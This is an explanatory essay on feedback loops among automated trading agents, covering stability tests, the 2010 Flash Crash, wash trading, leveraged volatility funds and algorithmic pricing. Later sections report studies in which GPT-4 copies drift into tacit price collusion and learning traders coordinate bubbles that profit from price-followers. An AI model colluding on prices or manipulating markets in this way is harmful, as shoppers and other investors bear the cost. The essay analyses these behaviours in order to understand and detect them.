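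The test is safe but often too strict. In the simple case where both methods apply directly, Mahrous and Di Pietro show that the single number equals the square root of the sum of the squared entries in the matrix, which is never smaller than the spectral radius. For the pair with influences of 0.5 and 1.5, it is √2.5, or 1.58, so the pair fails the test even though it settles. The gap can widen with more agents. In a ring of ten agents where each moves the next by 0.5, every disturbance halves each round, but the single number is again 1.58.

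The simpler test still has some advantages. With 20 agents, it needs 20 sensitivities instead of the 400 the matrix needs. Narang and colleagues also allow each agent to draw its data from a different source, whereas Mahrous and Di Pietro assume all agents share one. Where a rough estimate is available, I would start with the single number and work out the matrix only if the test fails.

### What happens above 1

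For spectral radii above 1, Mahrous and Di Pietro construct systems in which every learning method does badly for a while. Each system is in one of two hidden states, whose resting points lie far apart on opposite sides of zero. The agents' readings are so noisy that they can't reliably tell which state the system is in, and acting on the wrong one adds at least a fixed loss each round. If the spectral radius exceeds 1 by ε, expected losses accumulate steadily for about 1/(2ε) rounds, which is 5 rounds at 1.1 and 50 at 1.01. Sharing information would not help, because the proof also covers a central planner with access to every agent's readings.

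This proves that no general guarantee based on the spectral radius can extend above 1. Some systems above 1 may still avoid failure, and the agents in these particular systems may recover after the period the proof covers.

A loop can be stable even when the spectral radius is above 1. Suppose one program raises its output by 0.6 for each unit that the total rises, and another cuts its output by 0.6. The matrix records only the size of each reaction, so every entry is 0.6 and the spectral radius is 1.2. But the two reactions cancel, and the total goes straight back to the outside input. A reviewer who finds a spectral radius above 1 should therefore check the signs of the reactions, and whether they are as strong as the upper bounds in the matrix, before concluding that the loop is unstable.

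When the feedback strength is above 1, a stable point may be impractical to find even if it exists. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) studies a single forecaster whose predictions affect its own data. It proves that once the feedback strength passes 1, finding even an approximately stable model is in general as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. There is no known efficient method for finding one. The result holds even for simple squared losses and data that shift linearly, although efficient methods exist when the strength is only slightly above 1. The difficulty arises in models with many parameters, so it does not prevent calculating a resting volume.

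### Chaos, and stability on average

The results so far concern agents that jump to their best action each round. Many learning systems instead take small steps towards it, so step size matters too. *Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (Piliouras and Yu, 2022) models several forecasters of the same outcome, where each forecast pushes the outcome the opposite way. It proves that the forecasters converge if their steps are small enough. For any fixed step size, however, the system can become chaotic once the forecasters' combined influence is high enough. In this type of chaos, two runs from different starting points can repeatedly come very close together and then separate again. Each new forecaster adds influence, so enough of them can cause chaos even if each takes small steps.

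In one of their simulations, the forecasters had a combined influence of 14 and a step size of 0.05. The weight they placed on one feature should have settled at 0.7, but it moved chaotically throughout the 100 rounds shown. Under the update rule, each round multiplies a small error near 0.7 by 1 − 63 × the step size, or −2.15, so the forecasters overshoot by more than twice the original error. A step size of 0.03 would give −0.89, and small errors would die out. A factor below −1 shows only that the resting point is unstable, so proving chaos took further work.

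Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, proved a stability guarantee that holds for any number of agents, however strongly they affect each other. It requires bounded losses and agents that use *no-regret* algorithms, which do nearly as well over time as the best single fixed choice would have done on the same data. Under these conditions, the agents' whole history, taken as a mixture, is approximately stable, meaning that no agent could have done much better on average by sticking to one model. The mixture becomes more stable with time.

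This is a much weaker kind of stability than settling, as one of their examples shows. Suppose that when an app forecasts more than a 50% chance of a traffic jam, drivers stay away and the road is clear. Otherwise they all come and the road jams. If the app refits to the latest day only, its forecast alternates between 0 and 1 forever. If it refits to the average of all past days, the forecast approaches 50%, and no fixed forecast would have done noticeably better on the data. But the road still alternates between jammed and clear. The guarantee covers only the average, so it isn't enough for anyone who has to keep a number within limits in every round.

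The comparison with a fixed choice also uses the data that actually occurred, even though a different choice would have produced different data. The guarantee assumes bounded losses, so it doesn't rule out runaway growth in a case like the four 30% programs.

### Settling at a harmful level

A loop that settles can still do harm. Three programs set to 30% pass the stability test with a gain of 0.9, but each ends up selling ten times as much as 30% of outside trading.

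Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, constructed a more extreme case, in which retraining leads to the worst possible model. In a version with convenient numbers, a model has one setting, θ, and each retraining multiplies θ by 0.8, so the gain is 0.8 and θ shrinks to zero. The model's actual loss, once the data have reacted, is −0.3 × θ², where lower is better. At θ = 1 the loss is −0.3. On the current data, moving to 0.8 appears to improve the loss to −0.32, but once the data react, the loss is −0.19. The next retraining also appears to be an improvement and again makes the loss worse. The process ends at θ = 0, where the loss is highest. In this example, the same thing happens for any gain between 0.5 and 1, even though every gain in that range passes every convergence test.

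Accurate predictions don't prevent harm either. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that a forecaster can always predict social events accurately, regardless of how the predictions affect them, but that such predictions are often undesirable. Fybish and Susnjak describe how this could happen with software that estimates a patient's chance of dying. A high estimate may lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, and if the patient then dies, a check of the software's accuracy would count the prediction as a success.

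With several agents, the resting point also depends on whether each agent accounts for its own effect on the data. At the stable points that retraining reaches, every agent treats the data as fixed, whereas at a Nash equilibrium each agent allows for its own effect. Narang and colleagues note that it is an open question how either compares with the best outcome for the whole group. A reviewer should therefore calculate the resting level as well as the gain, and compare it with the level that the outside input alone would produce.

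## If the target is trading volume

A fund with a large holding to sell wants to know how much other investors would buy at close to the current price. It can't observe this directly, because the order book, the exchange's list of waiting offers to buy and sell, shows only what traders have chosen to display, and they can cancel at any moment. Volume is easier to measure and is a fair substitute on most days, because a market trades most when many investors want to buy and sell. A program that sells 9% of volume slows down when the market is quiet, speeds up when it is busy, and gives other traders little sign of how much it has left to sell.

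Volume counts every trade, including trades between people who don't intend to keep what they buy. Suppose a fund sells 100 contracts to a trader who resells them within seconds to a second trader, and so on until the fifth buyer, a pension fund, keeps them. Volume is 500, but the market has absorbed only 100 contracts. If no pension fund buys them, the traders can keep passing the same 100 contracts around, and volume keeps rising although nobody wants to hold them. Volume also rises when many owners rush to sell at once, so a selling program that follows volume may speed up just when buyers are scarcest.

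Gary Gensler, then chairman of the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), concluded from the Flash Crash of 2010 that "high trading volume is not necessarily a reliable indicator of market liquidity" (quoted in Euromoney's *Securities trading*). Liquidity here means the ease of trading without moving the price.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

The crash began in E-mini S&P 500 futures, the contracts that Filimonov and Sornette studied. The timeline below draws on *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, published that September by the staffs of the CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share trading. It also uses figures from *The Flash Crash* by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010), who had confidential records identifying the account behind every trade. All times are p.m., New York time.

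| Time | Events |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | With prices already volatile and buy orders thinning, the mutual fund company Waddell & Reed starts a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, as a hedge for shares it owns. The program aims for 9% of the previous minute's volume, without regard to price or time. |
| 2:32 to 2:41 | High-frequency traders, long-term investors and arbitrageurs buy the contracts. The arbitrageurs sell shares at the same time, which carries the selling into the stock market. |
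| 2:41 to 2:45 | The price drops steeply. Some high-frequency traders, who as a group have bought about 3,000 contracts, start selling aggressively. |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts, about 49% of all volume, but their combined holdings change by only about 200. |
| 2:45:28 | Buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remain, under 1% of the number at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard pauses trading for five seconds. |
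| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price soon steadies and begins to recover. |
| About 2:52 | The program completes its sale. |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is nearly back to its price before the drop. |

The E-mini fell 5.1% in 13 minutes and rose 6.4% in the next 23. Individual share prices swung more widely. Between 2:40 and 3:00, investors made over 20,000 trades, across more than 300 securities, at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels.

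Economists call the trading just before the pause a "hot potato" effect, because high-frequency traders were mostly passing contracts to each other. A rule to sell 9% of trading volume could respond to the 27,000 contracts they traded by selling up to 2,400 more in the next minute, although those traders had bought almost nothing on net. The regulators' staffs concluded that roughly this happened, with the program selling faster as volume rose even though the market had arguably not yet absorbed its earlier sales.

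The staffs also noted that the same company had made another very large sale within the previous year, using manual trading and algorithms that took account of price and time as well as volume. Selling the first 75,000 contracts that time took more than five hours.

### How much the volume rule explains

The rule best explains the speed of the sale, which took about 20 minutes. E-mini volume averaged about 5,900 contracts a minute over the previous three days. At that pace, a program selling 9% of volume would have sold about 530 contracts a minute and taken more than two hours to finish. Even at the roughly 11,000 a minute traded during the rest of 6 May, it would have taken over an hour.

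This speed mattered because the intermediaries who normally bridge the gap between buyers and sellers could hold few contracts. The 2017 version of *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko and colleagues, reports that high-frequency traders and market makers together never held more than 6,000 contracts at once on any of the four days studied. By the pause, the program had sold about 35,000. Over the same 13 minutes, accounts that finished the day as clear net sellers sold 83,599 more contracts than they bought, while clear net buyers bought 49,665 more than they sold. The difference of about 34,000 is close to the program's own sales, so the two groups would have roughly matched without the program if everyone else had traded the same way. This is only a rough guide, since other traders would surely have behaved differently in a calmer market. But it suggests that the program's size and speed were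 enough to overwhelm the intermediaries.

CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, objected that the sale was too small a part of trading to have driven the fall, since Waddell & Reed accounted for less than 5% of sales in the three and a half minutes before the low. *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) reports that the E-mini lost nearly 5% of its value in those minutes, which was most of its fall since 2:32, so the objection is serious. CME Group was defending its own market and a customer, but its figures fit the regulators' account where the two overlap.

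A share below 5% is compatible with a 9% rule. The program traded 9% of the previous minute's volume, so if volume grew by 80% from one minute to the next, its share of current volume would be 9 ÷ 1.8 = 5%. Some of its orders may also have gone unfilled, because about half were limit orders, which trade only at a set price or better, and buyers were leaving.

However, if volume did grow that quickly, the program's loop was probably not the main reason. Sustaining growth of 80% a minute would require a loop gain of about 1.8, so each contract sold would have to lead to about 20 contracts of trading. More likely, many other traders were reacting to the falling price.

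CME Group also pointed out that more than half of the sale took place while the market was rising. Its figures and the regulators' together indicate that the program sold about 40,000 contracts in the six and a half minutes after the pause. This was more than twice as fast as before the pause, yet the price rose for most of that time. Selling under the volume rule was therefore not enough to push the price down when there were plenty of buyers. The selling caused harm when buyers had withdrawn, a change that wasn't visible in the volume.

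The rule can't explain the whole day's losses either. At their lowest, broad share indices were 9 to 10% below their opening level, and only 5 to 6 percentage points of that came in the last four and a half minutes. Most of the rest came before the program started. The program also didn't trade individual shares such as Accenture, which dropped from about $40 to one cent after the E-mini had begun to recover.

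### Whether anyone can estimate the loop gain

The program would have accelerated just as much if every extra trade had come from traders who knew nothing of it. Showing that it was responding to volume generated by its own sales would require an estimate of k, the total number of contracts traded as a result of each contract it sold, because the feedback gain of a 9% rule is 0.09k.

Kirilenko and colleagues report that volume during the crash was about 14 times the size of the sale, but this figure is not such an estimate. If a program keeps its sales to 9% of volume, total volume while it runs will always be about 11 times its sales (1 ÷ 0.09 = 11.1), even if those sales cause no further trading. The reported ratio is probably 14 rather than 11 because Kirilenko and colleagues counted 36 minutes of trading, while the program ran for only 20.

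Comparing volume with its normal level also doesn't determine k. Fourteen times 75,000 contracts over 36 minutes is about 29,000 a minute, or five times the average for the previous three days. Suppose volume had settled. If the outside input had stayed at its normal level, the loop would have multiplied volume by five, which requires a gain of 0.8 and a k of about 9. If the outside input had instead risen to 4.5 times normal, a k of 1 would be enough. Anxious investors were trading more than usual, but nobody knows how much more.

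Minute-by-minute data would not easily solve the problem. The program's sales were a fixed share of the last minute's volume, so they rose and fell with it. If volume then rose again, an analyst couldn't tell whether the cause was the program's sales or whatever had raised volume in the first place. The branching ratio that Filimonov and Sornette estimated for that afternoon can't be used as k, because it is based on price changes and includes everybody's reactions. A good estimate of k would require minutes in which the program departed from its rule for some unrelated reason, such as a lost connection, and no such minutes are identified in the published record.

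### Competing explanations

Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders, whom many people blamed for the crash, did not cause it but made it worse. They looked at how the 16 most active intermediary accounts changed their holdings from second to second. On the three days before the crash, these accounts bought about 32 more contracts in a second when the price rose by one tick, the smallest possible change, than in a second when it didn't move. The relationship was much the same while prices were collapsing.

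The traders made it worse by racing to take the last orders at each price. Suppose buyers want only 100 more contracts at 1,000.00. A fast trader who expects the price to drop sells those 100 contracts first and offers to buy at 999.75. The price falls slightly sooner than it otherwise would, and slower traders get the worse price. On the three earlier days, high-frequency traders made 34% of all sales to waiting buyers but sold 55% of the last 100 contracts before a price drop. On 6 May these figures fell to 26% and 39%, partly because other traders were doing the same thing.

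The finding that these traders behaved as usual is solid, but it is weaker evidence about causes than it may seem, because agents that follow their usual rules can still amplify an unusually large sale. The study also doesn't independently support the official account, because the regulators' staffs relied partly on an early version of the study and several of its authors had worked for the CFTC.

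In 2015 US authorities accused Navinder Sarao, a futures trader in London, of contributing to the crash by *spoofing*, which means placing orders to mislead others and intending to cancel them. Sarao typically displayed offers to sell 2,400 contracts a few steps away from the current price, which made it look as though many people were waiting to sell.

Aldrich and colleagues checked whether such orders move prices, using not just completed trades but every order displayed in the top ten price levels on each side, recorded to the millisecond. Over 34 days, an extra 2,400 contracts at the levels Sarao used was associated with a price fall of at most 0.000135% in the next five seconds. Even repeated every five seconds for three and a half minutes, that effect would have totaled less than 0.01%, whereas the price fell nearly 5%. They judged it highly unlikely that Sarao caused the crash, and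 found the data consistent with the official explanation, a large sale in an already nervous market.

Their estimate applies to average conditions, and they concede that they can't rule out that some algorithms reacted to distant orders by leaving the market. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud later in 2016, but his plea doesn't establish whether his conduct caused the crash.

Menkveld and Yueshen (2019) argue for a third explanation in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, that arbitrage between trading venues broke down. Arbitrageurs normally buy E-mini contracts when they are cheap compared with SPY, a fund that holds the same shares as the index, and sell SPY at the same time. This lets a seller in the futures market reach buyers in the stock market. When arbitrageurs stop, the seller has to rely on buyers in the futures market. According to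 a summary by INSEAD Knowledge, the shares whose prices first diverged between venues were also the first to crash.

Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence suggestive, and the failure of arbitrage between the E-mini and SPY can't have started the steep fall, though it may have deepened it. Aldrich and colleagues report that the arbitrage failed at about 2:44:27, by which time the steep fall had been going on for at least two minutes. The explanation fits well with the volume rule, since a program that ignores price would keep selling after the arbitrageurs had gone.

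The cause of the recovery is also uncertain. Kirilenko and colleagues credit the five-second pause. Aldrich and colleagues found that prices kept falling for about 15 seconds after trading resumed. They also found that some SPY trades had been reaching the public data feed late since 2:42:45, so old and new prices alternated. These late reports stopped for a few seconds just before the market turned. Their preliminary explanation is that confusing data may have driven traders away and clean data brought them back, but the delays may only have been a symptom of heavy trading.

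### Simulated crashes

The crash happened only once, so researchers have built artificial markets in which they can repeat it and change one thing at a time. Aldrich and colleagues' model has two high-frequency traders and one agent that represents everyone else. At each step, the third agent randomly trades or adds an order. When the price has dropped at least two ticks over two steps, a high-frequency trader sells to every buyer at the best price and then offers to buy one tick lower. A run counts as a crash if the price moves more than 5% within about a minute.

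The result depended mainly on how often ordinary traders took part. Aldrich and colleagues ran the model 100 times at each setting. No runs crashed when ordinary traders had 80% of the turns, and 53 crashed when they had 50%. To represent Waddell & Reed, Aldrich and colleagues then raised the chance that an ordinary trade was a sale from 50% to 54%, with the same shift for new orders. Crashes rose to 2 at the 80% setting and 68 at the 50% setting. This shows that steady selling makes a crash more likely in such a market, but it doesn't test the volume rule, because the simulated seller doesn't speed up when volume rises.

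*A High-Frequency Model for Analyzing the 2010 Flash Crash and Mini Crash* simulates a market that includes an institutional seller imitating the selling program from the real crash. It repeats the crash many times under different settings. The size of the crash depended on the seller's share of trading volume, how much inventory market makers were willing to hold, and how often long-term investors traded.

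*Understanding Flash Crash Contagion and Systemic Risk* (Paulin, Calinescu and Wooldridge, 2018) models how a crash in one asset spreads to others. Funds borrow to buy several assets, and simulated algorithms trade each asset in its own order book. When a fund's losses push its borrowing above an agreed limit, it has to sell. Its orders push prices down, causing losses at other funds that own the same assets, which may then have to sell too.

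Paulin and colleagues found that when funds held very similar assets, spreading each fund's money over more assets could speed up or slow the contagion, depending on how many the fund already held. To their surprise, greater similarity between funds sometimes made the system more stable. They also found that precautions taken before a crash may work better than reactions during one. Their model has only one trading venue, so it can't reproduce the broken arbitrage that Menkveld and Yueshen describe.

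### When volume is the reward

Waddell & Reed's program had to follow trading volume, but if a program's job is to raise volume, the cheapest way is often to trade with itself, which is called *wash trading*. It sells from one account and buys with another. Its total holdings don't change and it takes no price risk, so it pays only the trading fee. An exchange that waives its own fees can produce volume this way for free.

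Cryptocurrency exchanges have a strong reason to do or tolerate this, because popular websites rank them by reported volume and new customers look at the rankings. The companies behind new tokens also want volume, since larger exchanges are more likely to list a token that appears to trade actively.

Cong, Li, Tang and Yang estimated the extent of wash trading on 29 exchanges in *Crypto Wash Trading* (2023). They looked for patterns that genuine trading usually produces, such as trade sizes that start with 1 more often than 9 and cluster at round numbers. Regulated exchanges showed these patterns, but many unregulated ones did not. They estimated that wash trades averaged over 70% of reported volume on the unregulated exchanges, and found that the false volume improved exchanges' rankings.

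The estimate relies on the ratio of irregular to round trade sizes. Suppose regulated exchanges have three irregular trades for every round one. An unregulated exchange with 100 round trades should then have about 300 irregular ones, so if it reports 900, the extra 600 are probably false. But ordinary trading algorithms also use irregular sizes, and if they are more common on unregulated exchanges, the method will overstate wash trading there. The 70% is also an average, and individual exchanges varied widely.

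False volume causes programs that follow volume to trade too much, even without a feedback loop between the programs. If 70% of reported volume is false, a program set to trade 10% of the total is trading the equivalent of a third of genuine volume. A wash-trading program that runs on a timer counts as outside input, so a reviewer who has measured outside input should still ask how much of it is genuine demand.

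Some companies sell fake trading volume. In October 2024, US prosecutors in Boston announced charges against several of them, including Gotbit and CLS Global, after an investigation in which the FBI created its own token, NexFundAI, and posed as a client. CLS Global agreed to plead guilty in January 2025. Gotbit and its founder, Aleksei Andriunin, pleaded guilty that March and gave up about $23 million in cryptocurrency. In an interview years earlier, Andriunin had described writing code that traded a token back and forth so that the token would qualify for listing.

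## If the target is a price or a volatility level

Many programs target a price, unlike the one that sold during the Flash Crash, which did not use price as an input. Some funds adjust their holdings to deliver a multiple of each day's price change, online sellers' software sets prices based on competitors' prices, and some trading programs buy whatever has just risen. These feedback loops can be tighter than those based on trading volume, because buying something tends to raise its price, and each seller's price is an input to its rival's software.

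### Funds that promise a multiple of the daily move

An inverse fund promises its investors the opposite of each day's change in some price, so if the price falls 3%, the fund should gain 3%. To do this, it keeps a short position in futures equal in size to its assets. The short position gains value when the price falls.

Suppose the fund has $100 million and the price rises 10%. The fund loses $10 million, which leaves $90 million, but the contracts it is short are now worth $110 million. To deliver the right return tomorrow, it needs a short position of only $90 million, so it has to buy $20 million of futures before the close. In general, after a rise of r, a fund of size A has assets of A(1 − r) and a short position of A(1 + r), so it must buy the difference, 2Ar.

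A fund that promises double the daily move also has to buy. With $200 million of assets, it holds $400 million of futures. After a 10% rise, it has $240 million of assets and needs $480 million of futures. Its position has grown only to $440 million, so it buys $40 million, which is again 2Ar. For any promised multiple m, the fund starts with mA of futures. A rise of r changes their value to mA(1 + r), but the fund needs mA(1 + mr), so it buys the difference, m(m − 1)Ar. Cheng and Madhavan published this formula in *The Dynamics of Leveraged and Inverse Exchange-Traded Funds* (2009).

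| Promised multiple of the day's move | Buying needed after a 1% rise, per $1 billion of assets |
|---|---|
| −2 | $60 million |
| −1 | $20 million |
| −0.5 | $7.5 million |
| 1 | None |
| 1.5 | $7.5 million |
| 2 | $20 million |
| 3 | $60 million |

After a fall, the same funds have to sell the same amounts. Funds that bet on a rise and funds that bet on a fall both trade in the direction the price has already moved, so their trades don't offset each other.

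To find the loop gain, a reviewer also needs to know how far the buying moves the price. Suppose $100 million of buying lifts it by 1%. After a 1% rise, a $2 billion inverse fund has to buy $40 million, which lifts the price another 0.4%, so the gain is 0.4. A 1% rise caused by news therefore grows to 1 ÷ (1 − 0.4), or about 1.7%. For a $4 billion fund, the gain is 0.8 and the final rise is 5%. At $5 billion, the gain is 1, and each 1% rise forces enough buying to cause another. The price then stops rising only when it attracts new sellers or the fund fails, since an inverse fund loses everything if the price doubles in a day.

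The fund follows the same rule at $2 billion and at $5 billion, but its gain can pass 1 just because it attracts investors or because trading is thinner than usual on the day it has to buy. Gains also add up across funds, so a $2.5 billion inverse fund and a $2.5 billion doubled fund in the same market would have a combined gain of 1.

### 5 February 2018

Several funds of this kind tracked futures on the VIX, an index of how much volatility the prices of S&P 500 options imply over the next month. Four such funds together held about $4 billion at the end of 2017, according to *The equity market turbulence of 5 February* (2018) from the Bank for International Settlements, an institution owned by central banks. If all four had multiples of −1 or 2, each 1% rise in the price of the futures required them to buy another $80 million of futures.

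On 5 February the S&P 500 fell 4.2% and the VIX rose 20 points, its largest daily increase since the crash of 1987. The VIX had been rising since the previous trading day, so other traders could work out that the funds would have to buy. They could also work out roughly when, because the funds rebalanced just before publishing their values at 4:15 p.m. At around 3:30 p.m. there were signs that these traders were already bidding up the futures. A higher price meant the funds had to buy even more. At 4:08 p.m., 115,862 contracts, about a quarter of the entire market, changed hands within one minute. XIV, one of the inverse funds, lost 84% of its value, and its issuer closed it under a clause that allowed termination after an 80% loss.

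The loop also reached the stock market. Dealers who sold VIX futures to the funds hedged by selling E-mini futures, and peaks and troughs in VIX futures came slightly before those in the E-mini.

Falling share prices would have raised the VIX even without the funds, so the question is how much the funds added. The VIX rose far more than its past relationship with share prices would predict, and far more than BIS's estimates of the change in expected volatility. In *Is the tail wagging the dog?*, a Bank of England staff blog post, Maizels (2018) adds that volatility in interest rates and currencies moved much less that day, which suggests a cause specific to the market for share volatility. But BIS's estimate is a residual, the part of the rise that its model of expectations can't explain, so it would also include a sudden increase in what frightened investors would pay for protection. BIS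 therefore says only that the funds "appear to have been a key factor".

Later research supports that judgment. Todorov's *Passive Funds Affect Prices* (2021) isolated the part of VIX futures prices associated with fund trading. Rebalancing to keep a promised multiple affected this part more than any other fund trading did, and amplified price changes. Augustin, Cheng and Van den Bergen, in *Volmageddon and the Failure of Short Volatility Products* (2021), likewise blame the need to rebalance in a volatile, concentrated market.

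Later that month, the fund company ProShares cut the multiple of its inverse volatility fund from −1 to −0.5 and the multiple of a leveraged fund from 2 to 1.5. As the table shows, each fund now has to buy $7.5 million per $1 billion after a 1% rise instead of $20 million, which reduces its loop gain by more than 60%.

### Prices set from rivals' prices

A pricing program that accounts for costs and buyers usually reaches a stable price, unlike the Amazon bots, but that price may be higher than it would be without the feedback loop.

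Suppose two shops each pay $20 for an item. Each sells 50 a day, minus 2 for every dollar of its own price, plus 1 for every dollar of its rival's. If each shop chooses its most profitable price while treating the other's as fixed, each charges $30, sells 20 items a day and earns $200 a day.

Now the second shop installs a program that instantly copies the first shop's price. The first shop can no longer win customers by undercutting, because its rival matches any cut. At a shared price p, the first shop sells 50 − p items and earns (p − 20)(50 − p), which is highest at $35. Each shop then sells only 15 items but earns $225. A single owner of both shops would also charge $35, so the copying rule produces the cartel price even though the shops never agreed on anything.

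Most programs are less extreme. If the second shop's program instead picks its own most profitable price each time the first shop changes its price, the first shop charges $30.71 and the second, which has the faster program, charges $30.18. Both prices are still above $30 because the first shop knows that if it raises its price, its rival will too.

Brown and MacKay found a similar pattern in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (2023), which uses hourly prices of allergy medicines at five large US online retailers. Two retailers could change their prices every hour, one daily and two only weekly. The faster retailers charged less for the same products, and their prices responded to changes by slower rivals. Brown and MacKay fitted a model of competition to the data and estimated that prices were about 5% higher than if all five had set prices simultaneously. This estimate depends on how the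 model represents shoppers' choices, because there was no comparable market without pricing algorithms.

A language model can reach high prices without a fixed formula. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had two copies of GPT-4 set prices for competing products over 300 rounds. Each could see past prices and its own profits, and could leave notes for itself. Nobody told the models to collude, but their prices settled above the competitive level. Small differences in wording affected prices, which were higher with a warning not to undermine profitability than with a reminder that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. The models also wrote in their plans that they were concerned about starting a price war.

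GPT-4 is an old model, and simulated shoppers are simpler than real ones, so the exact prices are a poor guide to what a current system would charge. Still, there is no obvious reason to expect lower prices from a more capable model given the same instruction to maximize profit.

The first shop's records would show a stable price and healthy profits, so a reviewer looking for losses or wild swings would miss this loop. A more useful check is to compare the actual price with an estimate of what the program would charge if rivals' prices stayed fixed. In the example, the actual price is $35 and the estimate is $30, so shoppers pay $5 more.

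### Traders that learn to exploit price-followers

On 5 February 2018, traders could profit by buying ahead of funds that had to follow the price. A simple example shows where such a profit comes from. Suppose several speculators buy an asset worth $100 and push its price up to $104, paying $102 on average. Other investors buy because the price has risen, and push it to $108. The speculators then sell at an average of $106, pushing the price back down to $104. They make $4 a share, which is the amount the other investors added to the price. Without those investors, the speculators would have sold at an average of $102 as the price fell from $104 back to $100, and made nothing.

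Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji investigated whether trading programs would discover this strategy on their own. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) summarizes their model, which contains investors who buy when prices rise, arbitrageurs with a limited ability to correct prices, and a few speculators with information about the asset's value. In the simulations, learning programs replace the speculators.

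*AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) explains *Q-learning*, the method these programs use to learn. Each program keeps a table with an estimated payoff for every combination of situation and action. After acting, it moves the relevant estimate part of the way towards the actual result. For example, if the estimate is 10, the result is 20 and new experience has a weight of 0.1, the new estimate is 11. The program sometimes tries other actions, but less often as its estimates improve. The programs in the new study also have a planning component, which helps them anticipate how a trade now will change the situation later.

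Dou gives two reasons why coordinating a bubble is hard. Once the price is far above the asset's value, each speculator is better off selling before the others. And if no large bubble forms, the others can do little to punish a speculator that stops coordinating. The programs acting as speculators nevertheless learned to coordinate, without communicating, through rules that changed how they traded when the price crossed certain thresholds. When the asset's true value rose, they bought together and pushed the price well above it, then sold until the price returned to the true value. Their profits came from the investors who followed the price. The programs settled on this strategy when feedback trading was strong, so the same objective, to maximize trading profit, became destabilizing because of who else was in the market.

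Programs without the planning component didn't produce these price swings. In the group's earlier work, they learned to trade less aggressively against each other, which raised their profits but made prices less informative. When the market had little random trading, they sustained this by punishing any program that traded too aggressively. When it had a lot, a few bad experiences led them to abandon aggressive strategies too soon. At intermediate levels, they did not collude. Goldstein calls the punishment mechanism "artificial intelligence" and the premature abandonment "artificial stupidity". High profits alone therefore don't show that an agent has understood its rivals.

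All this evidence comes from simulations, partly because there is no public data on which traders use which algorithms. Goldstein argues that the results should carry over to real markets better than the results of experiments with people do, since the programs can't distinguish a simulation from a real market. Even so, the real market may differ from the simulated one, in particular because actual price-followers can lose money, notice, and stop following. In the slides for the same talk, Goldstein (2026) also reports an early theoretical result that human traders may still have an advantage over AI in many cases.

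### Testing traders apart and together

Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, trained three kinds of trading agent on about two years of hourly prices for three cryptocurrencies. They gave each kind a different reward:

- An arbitrageur earned its return, with penalties for volatility and frequent trading.
- A manipulator earned a bonus for frequent trading, as a stand-in for wash trading and for trading ahead of others' orders.
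- A herd-follower earned a bonus for holding more of an asset after its price had risen, and less after it had fallen.

Herd-followers had the most frequent but shortest periods of heavy losses, while manipulators had the fewest but longest. Arbitrageurs had the steadiest returns relative to risk, although two of them learned to hold nothing. These comparisons are based on one training run per setup and on reading charts by eye.

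The study can't show a feedback loop, because each agent trained separately on recorded prices that its trades could not change. A companion paper, *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (Aldridge, 2026), puts the traders in one theoretical market, where their orders move the price. It shows that the herd-follower's short losing streaks are misleading. An agent that sells half of its full position after each fall is out of the market after two falls, so its losing streak can't last longer than that, but its sales help to prolong the decline for everyone else. A reviewer who judged the agent by its own losses would conclude it was fairly harmless.

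Arbitrageurs also behave differently when other traders are present. In Aldridge's model, traders seeking profit can follow the herd, trade against it or stay out. Trading against the herd always loses money, because the herd keeps pushing the price in the same direction and the model has no outside price to pull it back. Following the herd becomes more profitable as more traders do it. In one simulation, the tipping point was about 21% of traders following the herd. An initial share of 15% shrank to under 1%, while an initial share of 40% grew to 98%. When every profit-seeker followed the herd, an average run of falling prices lasted 3.59 periods, compared with 2.62 with the herd alone.

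Market makers, who earn a fee for taking the other side of trades, shortened these runs to 2.00 periods when only the herd was present. But they all left at once when the money following the herd passed a threshold, and returned only after that money had fallen by more than half. The model's biggest simplification is that it has no outside price, so it leaves out arbitrage, such as trading between the E-mini and SPY, which could counter the herd.

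### Why volatility doesn't reveal the loop

Monitoring volatility, or setting an agent to keep it below a limit, may not guard against such loops. Aldridge proves that in this model volatility can't be used to tell a market that amplifies price moves from one that dampens them. Each period's return is random news plus a push of fixed size, which follows the direction of the last move in an amplifying market and opposes it in a dampening one. Prices rise as often as they fall, so in both markets half of the returns include an upward push and half a downward one. Any given size of return is therefore as common in one market as in the other.

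The two markets differ in the order of their returns. If the push is as large as one standard deviation of the news, a fall leads to another fall 84% of the time in the herding market and 16% of the time in the dampening market. Runs of falls last 6.3 periods on average in the herding market and 1.2 in the dampening market.

A simple test is to count how often consecutive returns have the same sign. If they match more than half the time, that suggests herding. For an error rate of at most 5%, about 27 returns are enough when the push is as large as the news, but about 2,700 when it is a tenth as large. The proof assumes that news is equally volatile at all times, which is not true of real markets.

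In the cryptocurrency data from the October study, large hourly losses clustered, but the direction of one hour's return barely helped predict the next. Aldridge attributes the clustering to calm and volatile periods rather than to herding, so these data don't confirm the loop in the model. An analyst should therefore look for consecutive returns in the same direction, and check whether they become more common when more trend-following agents are active.

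### How soon learning traders might matter

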